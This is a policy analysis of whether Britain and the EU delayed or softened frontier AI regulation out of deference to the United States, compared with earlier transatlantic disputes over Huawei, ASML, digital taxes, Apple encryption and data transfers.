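# Deference to the United States in the delay of UK and EU frontier AI rules

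## Where Britain, the EU and the United States stood at the end of 2024

Critics say that other democracies, mainly Britain and the European Union, have deferred to the United States by delaying, weakening or dropping rules for the most powerful AI models because they feared Washington's reaction. Britain's Labour Party won the July 2024 general election promising binding rules for the companies that build those models, but had not passed them by December 2026. The EU did pass such rules in its 2024 AI Act, which also covers many everyday uses of AI. It then softened or delayed parts of the Act while American officials objected to it. Lobbying by AI companies and ministers' desire for investment and growth pushed in the same direction. The dispute is therefore largely about causes, and judging it requires knowing what each government had committed to before Donald Trump returned to the White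 House on 20 January 2025.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT. A handful of mostly American companies build them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the main argument for regulating these developers as well as their customers. A developer knows more about its model than a customer does, and only the developer can change the training data or teach the model to refuse a request for help with, say, a biological weapon. Opponents reply that the law should govern how people use a technology, that the gravest risks are speculative, and that rules built around the largest models would concentrate power in a few hands.

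### Labour's pledge and the bill that did not appear

Until 2024, British policy did not regulate AI developers directly. Conservative governments told existing regulators to oversee uses of AI in their own fields, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 that Britain would not rush to regulate. He instead set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI), with £100 million of public money, to test models that companies agreed to hand over, but it had no power to demand them. In February 2024, Sunak's government conceded in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* that there was a case for eventually placing binding requirements on the developers of highly capable models.

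Labour disagreed with Sunak's government over timing. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman in opposition, had mocked Sunak as an "inaction man". According to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, Kyle promised in February 2024 a statutory code requiring companies to share their test results. Labour's June 2024 manifesto, quoted by Computer Weekly, went further and promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

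Labour's wording softened once it was in office. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), which set out the government's programme for the session of Parliament, was delivered on 17 July and promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The government announced more than 35 bills with the speech but did not propose a specific AI law, as Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) reported.

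Over the autumn Kyle, now technology secretary, described a short bill that would turn the companies' voluntary undertakings into law and make AISI an arm's-length body, with its own legal standing outside his department. Computing reported that he had assured technology firms it would not become a "Christmas tree bill", the Westminster term for a bill to which everyone adds a favourite cause. On 3 December 2024 he told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he would leave the content of the voluntary code as it was: "I am merely putting it on to a statutory footing" (*Oral evidence*, 2024). He argued that no politician could go on television and justify leaving such a powerful technology to a voluntary code among the companies. Independence, he added, would protect AISI from the games of any minister, including himself.

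Kyle did not tell the MPs which of two voluntary codes he meant. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) recounts that in November 2023 nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed with several governments to submit frontier models for safety tests before release. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies pledged to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay below them and decide in advance what to do if a model crossed one. A law based on the testing agreements would have given AISI a right to examine models before the public could use them, while one based on the Seoul pledges would have held each company to a safety policy it wrote itself. Most contemporary descriptions of the bill, including that in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, mention compulsory testing before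 release.

Even sympathetic experts thought the bill would be hard to draft. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), written with people from industry, universities and civil society, supported both parts of the bill in principle. But its contributors doubted that all the Seoul pledges would translate into legal duties, and they left open what duties, if any, the law should impose. They wanted AISI to have no role in regulation, because companies might stop trusting an institute that could punish them. In September 2024 they advised ministers not to rush.

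Ministers did not rush. In the autumn government sources signalled a public consultation, the usual step before a bill of this kind, and Osborne Clarke noted at the turn of the year that it had yet to materialise. In November Kyle told a *Financial Times* conference that Britain would legislate in the following year, according to Tech Monitor. In December Margaret Jones, a technology minister in the House of Lords, said that the next steps "may be not this side of Santa". Krupa (2024), in *UK AI legislation could slip into 2025, minister suggests*, set her remark beside that of another minister, who admitted at almost the same hour that much of the paperwork was ready and only waiting for "sufficient attention". On 10 January 2025 the government told MPs, in a reply that Wiggin summarised, that it would consult shortly on "highly targeted" legislation. Three days later it published its response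 to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for data centres and the wider use of AI, and Burges Salmon read that response as moving the consultation to the spring. Trump took office a week after that. (The bill's later postponements, up to May 2026, belong to a different political climate.)

Nobody in government gave a full public explanation for Britain's delay, so any account of it rests on circumstance and anonymous sources. Growth was the first of Labour's declared missions, with a target of the fastest sustained growth in the G7, and ministers were counting on AI to help deliver it. Ritchie and colleagues suggest, as one possible reason, that ministers feared losing investment, above all American investment, from companies that can easily go elsewhere. Kyle's remarks lend this some support. He said that the companies outspent the entire British state on innovation, and that ministers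 should approach them with humility and the statecraft they had once reserved for other countries. He also told the December hearing that £24.3 billion of the £63 billion pledged at the government's investment summit was directly related to AI.

Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* cites two anonymous Labour sources who spoke after the event and gave conflicting accounts. One claimed that a bill had been ready before Christmas and that ministers held it back because it might make Britain less attractive for AI work. The other, a senior party figure, denied that there were any hard proposals. The December admission about finished paperwork makes the first account somewhat more believable, although that paperwork was for a consultation rather than a bill.

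### The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

The EU was much further along. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of it regulates how AI is used. It bans a few practices and sets requirements for "high-risk systems", its term for AI in listed sensitive areas such as hiring and policing. Rules for the models themselves came late in the drafting. Ritchie and colleagues date this change to June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release, when the European Parliament added provisions on general-purpose AI. Negotiators then created a stricter tier for the few largest models.

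The Act's term is "general-purpose AI (GPAI) model", meaning a model that can competently perform many kinds of task. Every company that puts one on the EU market, wherever it is based, has four basic duties:

- keep technical documentation of the model and give it to the authorities on request;
- supply information to the businesses that build products on the model;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
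- publish a summary of the content used in training.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence escape the two documentation duties, unless the model belongs to the stricter tier.

That tier is for models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that a failure or misuse could do harm across the whole Union. Capability is hard to define in law, so legislators used the amount of computation in training as a proxy. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs), or ten trillion trillion elementary calculations such as multiplying two numbers. More computation has tended to produce more capable models, and a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. Only a handful of models were above the threshold when negotiators proposed it. A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive,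 within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It may then argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold that does. Developers in this tier must test their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

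The Act staged all this over three years. As adopted in 2024, the timetable ran as follows.

| Date | What begins |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | GPAI duties, for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce the GPAI duties and impose fines; rules for the listed high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2027 | GPAI duties for models already on the market before August 2025; rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

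A later issue of Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reported that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules. The EU postponed them in 2026.

The Commission can fine a company that breaches the GPAI duties up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €100 billion in annual sales could be fined up to €3 billion. The maximum for banned practices is higher, at 7% or €35 million. Since the fines depend on worldwide sales and the largest developers are American, a fine for any serious breach would probably fall on an American company, which partly explains Washington's interest in the law.

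In December 2024, British ministers could let their pledge lapse by doing nothing, but a date in the EU's AI Act could change only if the Commission proposed an amendment and the Parliament and the member states agreed to it, a process that would leave a public record. Quiet concessions were easier to make in the Code of Practice, the voluntary document that developers would be able to use to show compliance. Independent experts were still drafting it, and how demanding the Act's duties would be in practice depended largely on it.

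### Washington under Biden

American policy in 2024 was closer to the European position than later events might suggest. President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold and more than any model known at the time had used. They had to describe how they protected the model from theft and hand over the results of their safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. The order did not require a licence or give officials the power to stop a release. Any president can revoke a predecessor's order, and the Republican Party promised in its July 2024 platform to revoke this one.

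In addition to the order, the White House had voluntary commitments from AI companies. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their models internally and externally before release, share information about risks, protect their unreleased models and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September. The American AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, tested models by agreement with developers, much as the British one did. Ritchie and colleagues report that dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, urged Congress to preserve it. Congress passed no law on frontier models. California's legislature passed a bill on them, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

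The three governments had fairly similar outlooks. Lewis Silkin notes that Britain and the United States had both signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, an international treaty, and the EU had signed it too. American criticism of European rules nonetheless predates Trump. Bloomberg reported in October 2023 that the US State Department had warned Brussels that the draft AI Act would favour companies that could afford to comply and hurt smaller ones. The EU adopted the Act the following year with its rules on general-purpose AI included.

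### What counts as deference

Deference here means that a government delays, weakens or drops a planned rule because it expects American displeasure or retaliation. The definition excludes governments that come to agree with the American view on the merits and governments that fear only the companies. A minister who worries that a developer will build its next data centre in another country is responding to a commercial threat. The case becomes deference when the minister expects the American state to take the company's side. Ministers often have both fears at once, and four questions help to separate them.

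1. Had the government committed itself to the rule? A government cannot yield on a rule it never meant to make. A statute is stronger evidence of intent than a manifesto, and a manifesto is stronger than a minister's remark.
2. Did Washington object to it specifically? Complaints about European overregulation in general are weak evidence. A demand that names a law, or better still a particular duty, is much stronger.
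3. Did the change follow the objection and match it? A delay that began before the objection needs some other explanation, at least for its beginning. A government that gives way on exactly the points Washington complained of, and keeps the rest, gives more reason for suspicion than one that shelves a whole programme.
4. Do domestic causes explain the change as well? If lobbying, a growth policy or a crowded parliamentary timetable would have produced the same result, American pressure was at most one cause among several.

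Asking whether anyone made a specific objection can miss cases where a government retreated because it expected one. Evidence of this has to come from ministers' own words, leaked papers or officials who describe the discussions.

Britain's commitment to legislate on frontier AI was real, if loosely worded. Accounts from the time describe no American objection to the bill, and the United States then had reporting duties of its own. The government left the bill out of the King's Speech in July, before the American election of 5 November, so Trump's victory cannot explain the omission. Possible explanations are the government's growth policy, its wish for investment and the difficulty of drafting the bill. The ten weeks between the election and the inauguration are harder to interpret. Ministers knew by then that Biden's order would probably be revoked, and they may have preferred to wait and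 see what replaced it. But Kyle defended the bill in detail before the committee four weeks after Trump won, and on 10 January 2025 the government repeated its promise to legislate.

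## Earlier disputes over 5G, digital taxes and data, and who gave way

American officials pressed allies to change their technology policies long before Britain promised a law on frontier AI. Seven of these disputes are better documented than the British bill, with published threats, dated decisions and in some cases ministers' own explanations. The ally gave way in four, a fifth ended in a truce, and in the other two the EU went ahead despite American objections.

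Several of the disputes concern digital services taxes, which countries charge on the revenue that large online platforms earn from users there. Most of the firms that pay them are American. The US usually responds under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets it impose tariffs over foreign practices it judges unfair to US business.

| Rule in dispute | What Washington wanted | Instrument | Outcome |
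| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU limits on sending personal data abroad, 2015–2023 | Free flow of data to US companies | Negotiation | EU court struck down two agreements; Washington changed its surveillance rules |
| Dutch export licences for ASML's chipmaking machines, 2018–2023 | No advanced machines for China | Lobbying and shared intelligence | Dutch let a licence lapse, then tightened controls in 2023 |
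| French and other European digital taxes, 2019–2021 | Repeal | Section 301 tariffs | Truce in October 2021; five states kept their taxes |
| British 35% cap on Huawei in 5G, 2020 | A complete ban | Warnings, then a rule cutting off Huawei's chips | Removal order, 14 July 2020 |
| British order to Apple over encrypted data, 2025 | No access to Americans' data | Diplomatic pressure | US announced withdrawal on 18 August; narrower order in September |
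| Canadian digital tax, 2025 | Repeal | End of trade talks | Repeal announced on 29 June, two days later |
| EU fines on Apple, Meta and Google, 2025 | An end to such fines | Threat of Section 301 tariffs | Fines in April and September |

### Huawei and British 5G networks

On 28 January 2020 Boris Johnson's government gave Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, a limited role in building Britain's 5G mobile networks. Dominic Raab, in *Foreign Secretary's statement on Huawei*, told MPs that "high risk vendors" would be kept out of safety-critical networks and sensitive functions and could supply at most 35% of the rest. Only three large companies could supply key parts of the networks, so a complete ban would have left operators with two. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, US secretary of state Mike Pompeo warned at one point that a deal with Huawei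 endangered intelligence sharing with Britain. Raab assured MPs that the way Britain built its public networks had nothing to do with how it shared classified data.

Ministers also faced pressure from their own party. In March, 38 Conservative MPs voted to exclude Huawei by the end of 2022, and the government won by only 24 votes. BBC News reported in *Huawei* that Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, had tried to prevent the revolt by saying the government wanted to stop using such suppliers altogether, though he promised only to do so within the five-year Parliament.

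An American export rule then made the British policy unworkable. In May 2019 Washington had put Huawei on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before providing listed companies with American technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, thought this manageable because the controls generally applied only to products with more than 25% American content, and Huawei had stockpiled parts and designed its own replacement chips. On 15 May 2020 the U.S. Department of Commerce extended the controls to those chips in *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List*. Factories anywhere in the world would now need a licence to make chips to Huawei's designs if they used American equipment, and almost all did.

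The rule damaged the British safeguards in two ways. First, Britain relied on a laboratory in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine Huawei's products for flaws. The NCSC directed the laboratory, but it belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary and so was on the Entity List, and Huawei could no longer send it the affected equipment or designs. Second, Huawei would have to rebuild its products around other companies' chips, or have chips made without American tools, and the NCSC did not trust it to do either safely. The agency also thought it highly likely that Washington would keep changing the rule until it had the desired effect.

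On 14 July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and told operators to remove all of it by the end of 2027. Ministers made the decision "in response to new US sanctions", according to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*. Johnston (2020), in *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost*, reported that it would cost up to £2 billion and delay the network by up to three years. That evening Trump claimed credit for countries dropping Huawei. "I did this myself, for the most part," he said, according to a White House (2020) transcript, adding, "If they want to do business with us, they can't use it." The next day the health secretary, Matt Hancock, denied that Trump alone was responsible, as City AM's *Trump on UK’s Huawei U-turn* reported.

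The American rule was the new element in July. The NCSC had already known about Huawei's software and the Chinese state in January, when it judged the risk manageable. Ministers could still fairly reply that they had followed security advice, since Huawei's software had long worried British engineers and Raab's criteria for a high-risk vendor included its ties to its home state. They also did not copy Washington everywhere. They gave fibre broadband operators up to two more years to stop buying from Huawei, because an immediate ban would have left the operators dependent on one supplier. Rebel MPs might have forced a ban eventually, so one can safely attribute to Washington at most the ban's speed and the firm date for removal.

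Huawei is an awkward example of deference because Washington changed the facts on which Britain's cap depended. Fear of American anger alone does not explain why Britain abandoned the cap, since it had lived with that anger for months. The NCSC's expectation of further sanctions is the part of the record closest to the definition of deference.

### ASML and the sale of chipmaking machines to China

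The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Dutch authorities licensed the sale of one to a Chinese customer in 2018, and the Trump administration tried to stop it. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, citing unnamed sources, reports that Pompeo lobbied the Dutch government and that White House officials showed Prime Minister Mark Rutte a classified intelligence report. Evertiq's *Dutch cancel ASML chip-equipment sale to China* reports at least four meetings with Pompeo. The licence expired before ASML shipped the machine, and the government did not renew it, according to Silicon UK's *US ‘Pressured’ Netherlands To Block China Chip Equipment Sale*.

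The second round, under Biden, concerned an older generation of machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. In March 2023 the Dutch government told parliament that it would require export licences for the most advanced of them, which it did from 1 September. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) identified these as its TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and later immersion systems. In the Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, gave national security as the reason, since advanced chips have military uses. The government described the measure as neutral between countries and did not mention the United States. AFP's *Dutch restrictions on chip exports set for September* (2023) nevertheless attributed it to American pressure.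 A later prime minister, Dick Schoof, confirmed in Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025) that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard", but insisted that the two governments were "aligned" on China.

Schoof may well have been right about that. The military argument is plausible, and the Netherlands, unlike Britain, never published an assessment that contradicted its later policy. But the Dutch had approved the 2018 sale before the lobbying began, so they did not consider it too dangerous then. The intelligence report could have changed Rutte's mind on the merits, which would be persuasion rather than deference. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did, because the report is classified.

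US demands continued after the Dutch made concessions. In October 2023 Washington unilaterally restricted sales of another ASML machine, and The Next Web's *Dutch MPs criticise new US export ban on ASML chip machine* (2023) described the anger in The Hague. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China Committee, urged the secretary of state to curb shipments of DUV machines that ASML planned for that autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).

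In the Huawei and ASML disputes, Washington wanted its allies to control technology more tightly, at the expense of Chinese buyers and sellers. The AI disputes are more like the tax disputes, because the rules that American officials dislike fall on American companies.

### Digital taxes in Europe and Canada

France's finance minister introduced a digital services tax on 6 March 2019, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted joint statement on a transitional approach to existing unilateral measures*, and it became law that summer. The United States opened a Section 301 investigation and in December proposed duties of up to 100% on about $2.4 billion of French goods, including sparkling wine and cheese. President Emmanuel Macron then agreed with Trump to postpone collecting the tax during 2020 while governments negotiated a global solution. The talks had produced nothing by the end of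 the year, and France resumed collecting.

By then other countries had similar taxes. The law firm Kelley Drye's *United States Reaches Deal with Austria, France, Italy, Spain* recounts that in March 2021 the US Trade Representative proposed 25% duties on lists of products from Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and Britain. Washington suspended the duties before they took effect. On 8 October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed the outline of a global tax scheme. One part, Pillar One, would let countries tax a share of the profits the largest multinationals earn from their residents. Thirteen days later Austria, France, Italy, Spain and Britain reached a truce with the United States.

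*Six country Joint Statement on transitional approach to existing unilateral measures* (EY, 2021) explains that the five countries could keep their digital taxes until Pillar One took effect. In return, they promised to credit companies for any interim tax above what Pillar One would have charged. A company that paid £50 million in British digital tax during the interim period, when Pillar One would have cost it £30 million, could set the other £20 million against its later British bill under Pillar One. The United States cancelled the suspended duties, but the US trade representative's office (USTR) said it would go on opposing digital taxes that other trading partners introduced on their own.

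The Europeans never had to repeal a tax, while Washington obtained an end date and limited what its companies would finally pay. The six governments extended the truce in the Austrian Finance Ministry's *Updated Joint Statement*, but it expired in mid-2024 with Pillar One still not in force. The taxes outlasted the truce, though Britain's came under American pressure again in 2025 and 2026.

Canada announced a digital tax in 2020 but did not enact it until 2024. The truce did not protect Canada, because it covered only taxes that the five European states had enacted before 8 October 2021. Canada's tax was backdated to January 2022 and applied to revenue from online marketplaces, advertising, social media and the sale of user data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department of Finance announced repeal of digital services tax*. The first payments were due on Monday 30 June 2025.

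The preceding Friday, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada and called its digital services tax a "blatant attack" on American technology companies, according to TechRepublic's *Canada Withdraws Digital Services to Restore US Trade Talks* (2025). Late on Sunday, the Canadian government cancelled the collection due the next day and promised a bill to repeal the tax. Trump and Prime Minister Mark Carney agreed to resume talks and aim for a deal by 21 July, according to Reuters' *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance stalled trade talks with U.S* (2025).

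This is the clearest case of deference among the seven. Canada had passed a law, Trump complained about that law specifically, and within two days Canada announced its repeal. Ministers announced it "to support those negotiations" (Department of Finance Canada, *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations*, 2025) and offered no other reason. They did mention, in the full text republished by the customs brokers' association CSCB, that Canada had always preferred a multilateral agreement, but none was in sight that weekend, so this preference cannot explain the timing. Canada gained little from the concession. The July deadline passed without a deal, and on 1 August Trump raised the tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%.

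### Britain's order to Apple

In January 2025 the Home Office secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data that customers had stored under Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts backups so that Apple cannot read them. It used a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A company that reveals it has received such a notice commits a crime, according to JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US*. The press learned of the order in February. The order covered users worldwide, including Americans, and Apple responded by withdrawing the setting from British customers.

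Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told members of Congress that month that the order might breach an agreement under which British police obtain data directly from American companies. On 18 August she announced on X that Britain had agreed to drop the order, according to Nextgov's *UK ‘agreed to drop’ backdoor encryption demand for Apple, DNI says* (2025). The Home Office would neither confirm nor deny that the order existed, according to SiliconANGLE's *US spy chief says UK has dropped backdoor order for Apple* (2025).

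Gabbard's wording was narrower than many headlines. *UK Drops Apple Backdoor Request* (Jackson, 2025) quotes her as saying the order would have opened "the protected encrypted data of American citizens". In early September the Home Office issued a new order for access to encrypted backups, this time limited to British users, according to people briefed on the matter cited in Ars Technica's *UK once again demands backdoor to Apple’s encrypted cloud storage* (2025).

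If these accounts are right, Britain gave way on exactly the point Washington objected to and kept the rest of its policy. This close match is good evidence that the objection caused the change, although Apple was also fighting the order and British privacy campaigners opposed it. The case also suggests that a government can sometimes satisfy Washington by exempting Americans, without giving up much of its policy. That option would not be available for a law on frontier AI, since most of the companies it would regulate are American.

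### Where the EU held firm

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, governs how companies anywhere handle the personal data of people in the Union and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. American companies and officials lobbied against parts of it during drafting. The longest conflict, however, was over an older principle the regulation kept, that companies may send personal data abroad only if it will be adequately protected there. The EU's Court of Justice interprets this as protection essentially equivalent to the EU's own.

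In 2000 the European Commission accepted a set of privacy promises, called Safe Harbour, that let companies send personal data to the United States. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, challenged Facebook's transfers after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how much access American intelligence agencies had to such data. The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour on 6 October 2015. The Commission negotiated a replacement, Privacy Shield, which the court struck down on 16 July 2020. In October 2022 President Biden signed an order that limited surveillance and created a body to hear Europeans' complaints. A third agreement, based on that order, took effect in July 2023, and a lower EU court upheld it in September 2025.

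This firmness came from an individual's complaint and from judges whom no minister could instruct. The Commission had little to do with it, having wanted data to keep flowing, negotiated both failed agreements and defended them in court. Washington changed its own rules in response to the outcome.

The 2025 fines are better evidence of the Commission's own resolve, because it chose to impose them while Trump was threatening Europe with tariffs. On 23 April it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the conduct of the largest online platforms. Apple had stopped app developers from directing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta had made users choose between paying and accepting personalised advertising. The White House called the fines economic extortion. On 5 September the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its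 own advertising services, and Trump threatened a Section 301 case the same day.

Even so, the Commission may have moderated its decisions. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and Apple's was less than 0.2%. In the days before the Google decision, the press reported that the EU's trade commissioner had held it up because he feared its effect on tariff talks. Britain and Canada changed their rules in public, but a regulator that can choose the size and timing of a penalty can concede a good deal without withdrawing anything.

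### What separates the two groups

Specific threats alone do not explain why some governments gave way, since Canada, France and, over Google, the Commission all faced them. Those threatened differed in how much they stood to lose and how easily they could bear the loss. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, and Trump had suspended the talks on which relief from his tariffs depended. British 5G relied on a manufacturer whose chips came from factories that used American tools. In both cases Washington could do serious damage quickly by acting on a single point.

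Joint bargaining and a large market helped the Europeans. The five states in the tax truce bargained together, backed by a global negotiation, and the EU's market of about 450 million people is too valuable for large platforms to leave. EU membership did not protect the Dutch, however, because member states decide jointly on competition and data protection but issue their own export licences. Washington could therefore deal with the Dutch government alone.

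The role of courts is easier to isolate, because in the data cases they overrode a Commission that wanted to compromise. Canada's experience shows that a statute alone gives less protection. A finance minister stopped the collection of a tax that Parliament had enacted, weeks or months before Parliament could vote on its repeal. Nobody outside government could insist that the law be applied that weekend, whereas Schrems could take his complaint to a regulator and then to the courts.

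Seven disputes are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. The EU is the only government that clearly held firm, and it has both a large market and courts that private complainants can use. The list also omits any government that retreated before Washington objected. Subject to those limits, the British AI bill of 2024 had few of the protections that helped in these cases. Britain was acting alone and had no statute for a court to enforce. The AI Act was law across the whole EU, but the Commission would decide when to open a case against a model developer and how much to fine it, the same discretion it had used with Apple, Meta and Google.

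## January and February 2025: Washington's new position and the Paris summit

In its first six weeks, Donald Trump's second administration openly opposed foreign regulation of American technology companies, though it seldom complained about AI laws. Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Vice President JD Vance attacked European tech regulation at a summit in Paris, and a memorandum of 21 February made tariffs a response to foreign rules as well as foreign taxes. In the same weeks, Britain refused to sign an international statement on AI, and the European Commission gave up a proposed law on AI liability. Critics saw Washington's influence in both decisions.

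### The end of Biden's order

On 20 January, his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's AI order in an executive order that cancelled many of his predecessor's measures. He formally notified Congress in March, in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Developers no longer had a legal duty to report their largest training runs or hand over safety test results. The practical effect was modest because the Commerce Department had not finished its rule for regular reporting. The change mattered more to Britain politically, since Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, could no longer present compulsory testing as something close to American practice.

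Three days later Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* quotes the order's stated policy, which was to "sustain and enhance America's global artificial intelligence (AI) dominance". Trump gave his advisers 180 days, until 22 July, to write an action plan, and told them to review what agencies had done under Biden.

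The new order dealt with American agencies and did not address foreign laws. Allies could infer that Washington would not regulate frontier AI itself, but the order did not indicate whether Washington would object if they did. Trump was more direct about other European measures. In a video address to the World Economic Forum in Davos, also on 23 January, he complained about the EU's cases against Apple, Google and Facebook and called them a form of taxation.

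### Vance's speech in Paris

The AI Action Summit met in Paris on 10 and 11 February, after the safety summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul. Vance spoke for about 15 minutes on the second day. He does not mention the AI Act in the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), although its first bans had taken effect nine days earlier.

Vance's remarks on AI regulation were general. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and called for international rules that foster the technology instead of strangling it. He asked Europeans in particular to be more optimistic, and invited other countries to follow the American model "if it makes sense for your nations". He spoke most sharply about the treatment of American technology companies. He said the administration was troubled by reports that foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws"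 on them, and that "America cannot and will not accept that". He named no government or measure. The British bill would have fitted the description, but so would a new digital tax or competition case.

Vance did name two other EU laws. He accused the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, of policing "so-called misinformation". He argued that protecting a child from a predator online was very different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion. He also complained that the General Data Protection Regulation was costly for smaller firms, some of which had blocked European users to avoid the risk of fines. Neither law requires developers to test frontier models or to protect those models from theft.

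Vance opened by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and later said the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He also argued that the companies asking most loudly for safety rules are often those that already dominate the market, so governments should ask whom the rules would benefit. This argument is strongest against rules that burden small competitors and weaker against Labour's plan, which would have covered only the few companies building the most powerful models. Even so, a law of that kind could still discourage a smaller company from growing to the point where the law would cover it.

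Near the end he added that safety concerns do not all "go out the window". He also promised to protect national security by keeping American AI and chips from adversaries. He warned his audience that partnering with authoritarian regimes is never worthwhile, citing cheap 5G equipment as an example.

Vance's speech is weak evidence of pressure on the AI Act or the British bill if the test is whether Washington objected to a specific rule. It is better evidence that the administration would treat regulation of American technology companies as a dispute between governments. European leaders were also changing their tone independently of Vance. President Emmanuel Macron told the summit "We need these rules for AI to move forward", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, but he also wanted regulation to be "smart". Commission President Ursula von der Leyen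 emphasised innovation and open source.

### The declaration Britain would not sign

The summit's main text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, imposed no duties. Signatories endorsed wider access to AI, international cooperation, environmental sustainability and AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They also wanted to avoid concentrated markets and encourage uses of AI that benefit workers. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that EU delegations had the text by 7 February, before the summit.

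About 60 countries signed the declaration, including France, China, India, Japan, Australia and Canada, but the United States and Britain did not. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* mentions reports that the Americans had raised concerns about the wording, which included "sustainable and inclusive". Washington gave no official reasons.

A government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign because it had too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on "harder questions around national security". LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports that a Downing Street spokesman, asked about the American refusal, said "This isn't about the US". He said the decision reflected the national interest and a balance between opportunity and security.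 Officials also pointed out that Britain had signed the summit's agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

Many people did not believe the government's explanation or could not see what it meant. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the text Britain disagreed with. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, wondered in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* whether ministers objected to anything in particular or were "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". An unnamed Labour MP told the Guardian that Britain had little strategic choice but to follow the United States. The fact-checking charity Full Fact said the refusal to sign endangered Britain's reputation for work on AI safety. The trade body UKAI welcomed the decision, partly because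 it preserved "opportunities to work closely with our US partners".

The official explanation has some support. Gaia Marcus, the Ada Lovelace Institute's director, also thought the declaration was weak because it did not build on the safety commitments of earlier summits and offered no means of holding companies to account. The Law Gazette concluded that Britain and the United States had refused to sign "apparently for contrary reasons", with Britain finding the text too vague and Washington disliking regulation in general. In July, Twycross (2025), a minister answering a question from a member of the House of Lords, repeated the government's explanation almost word for word and said it still intended to legislate on AI.

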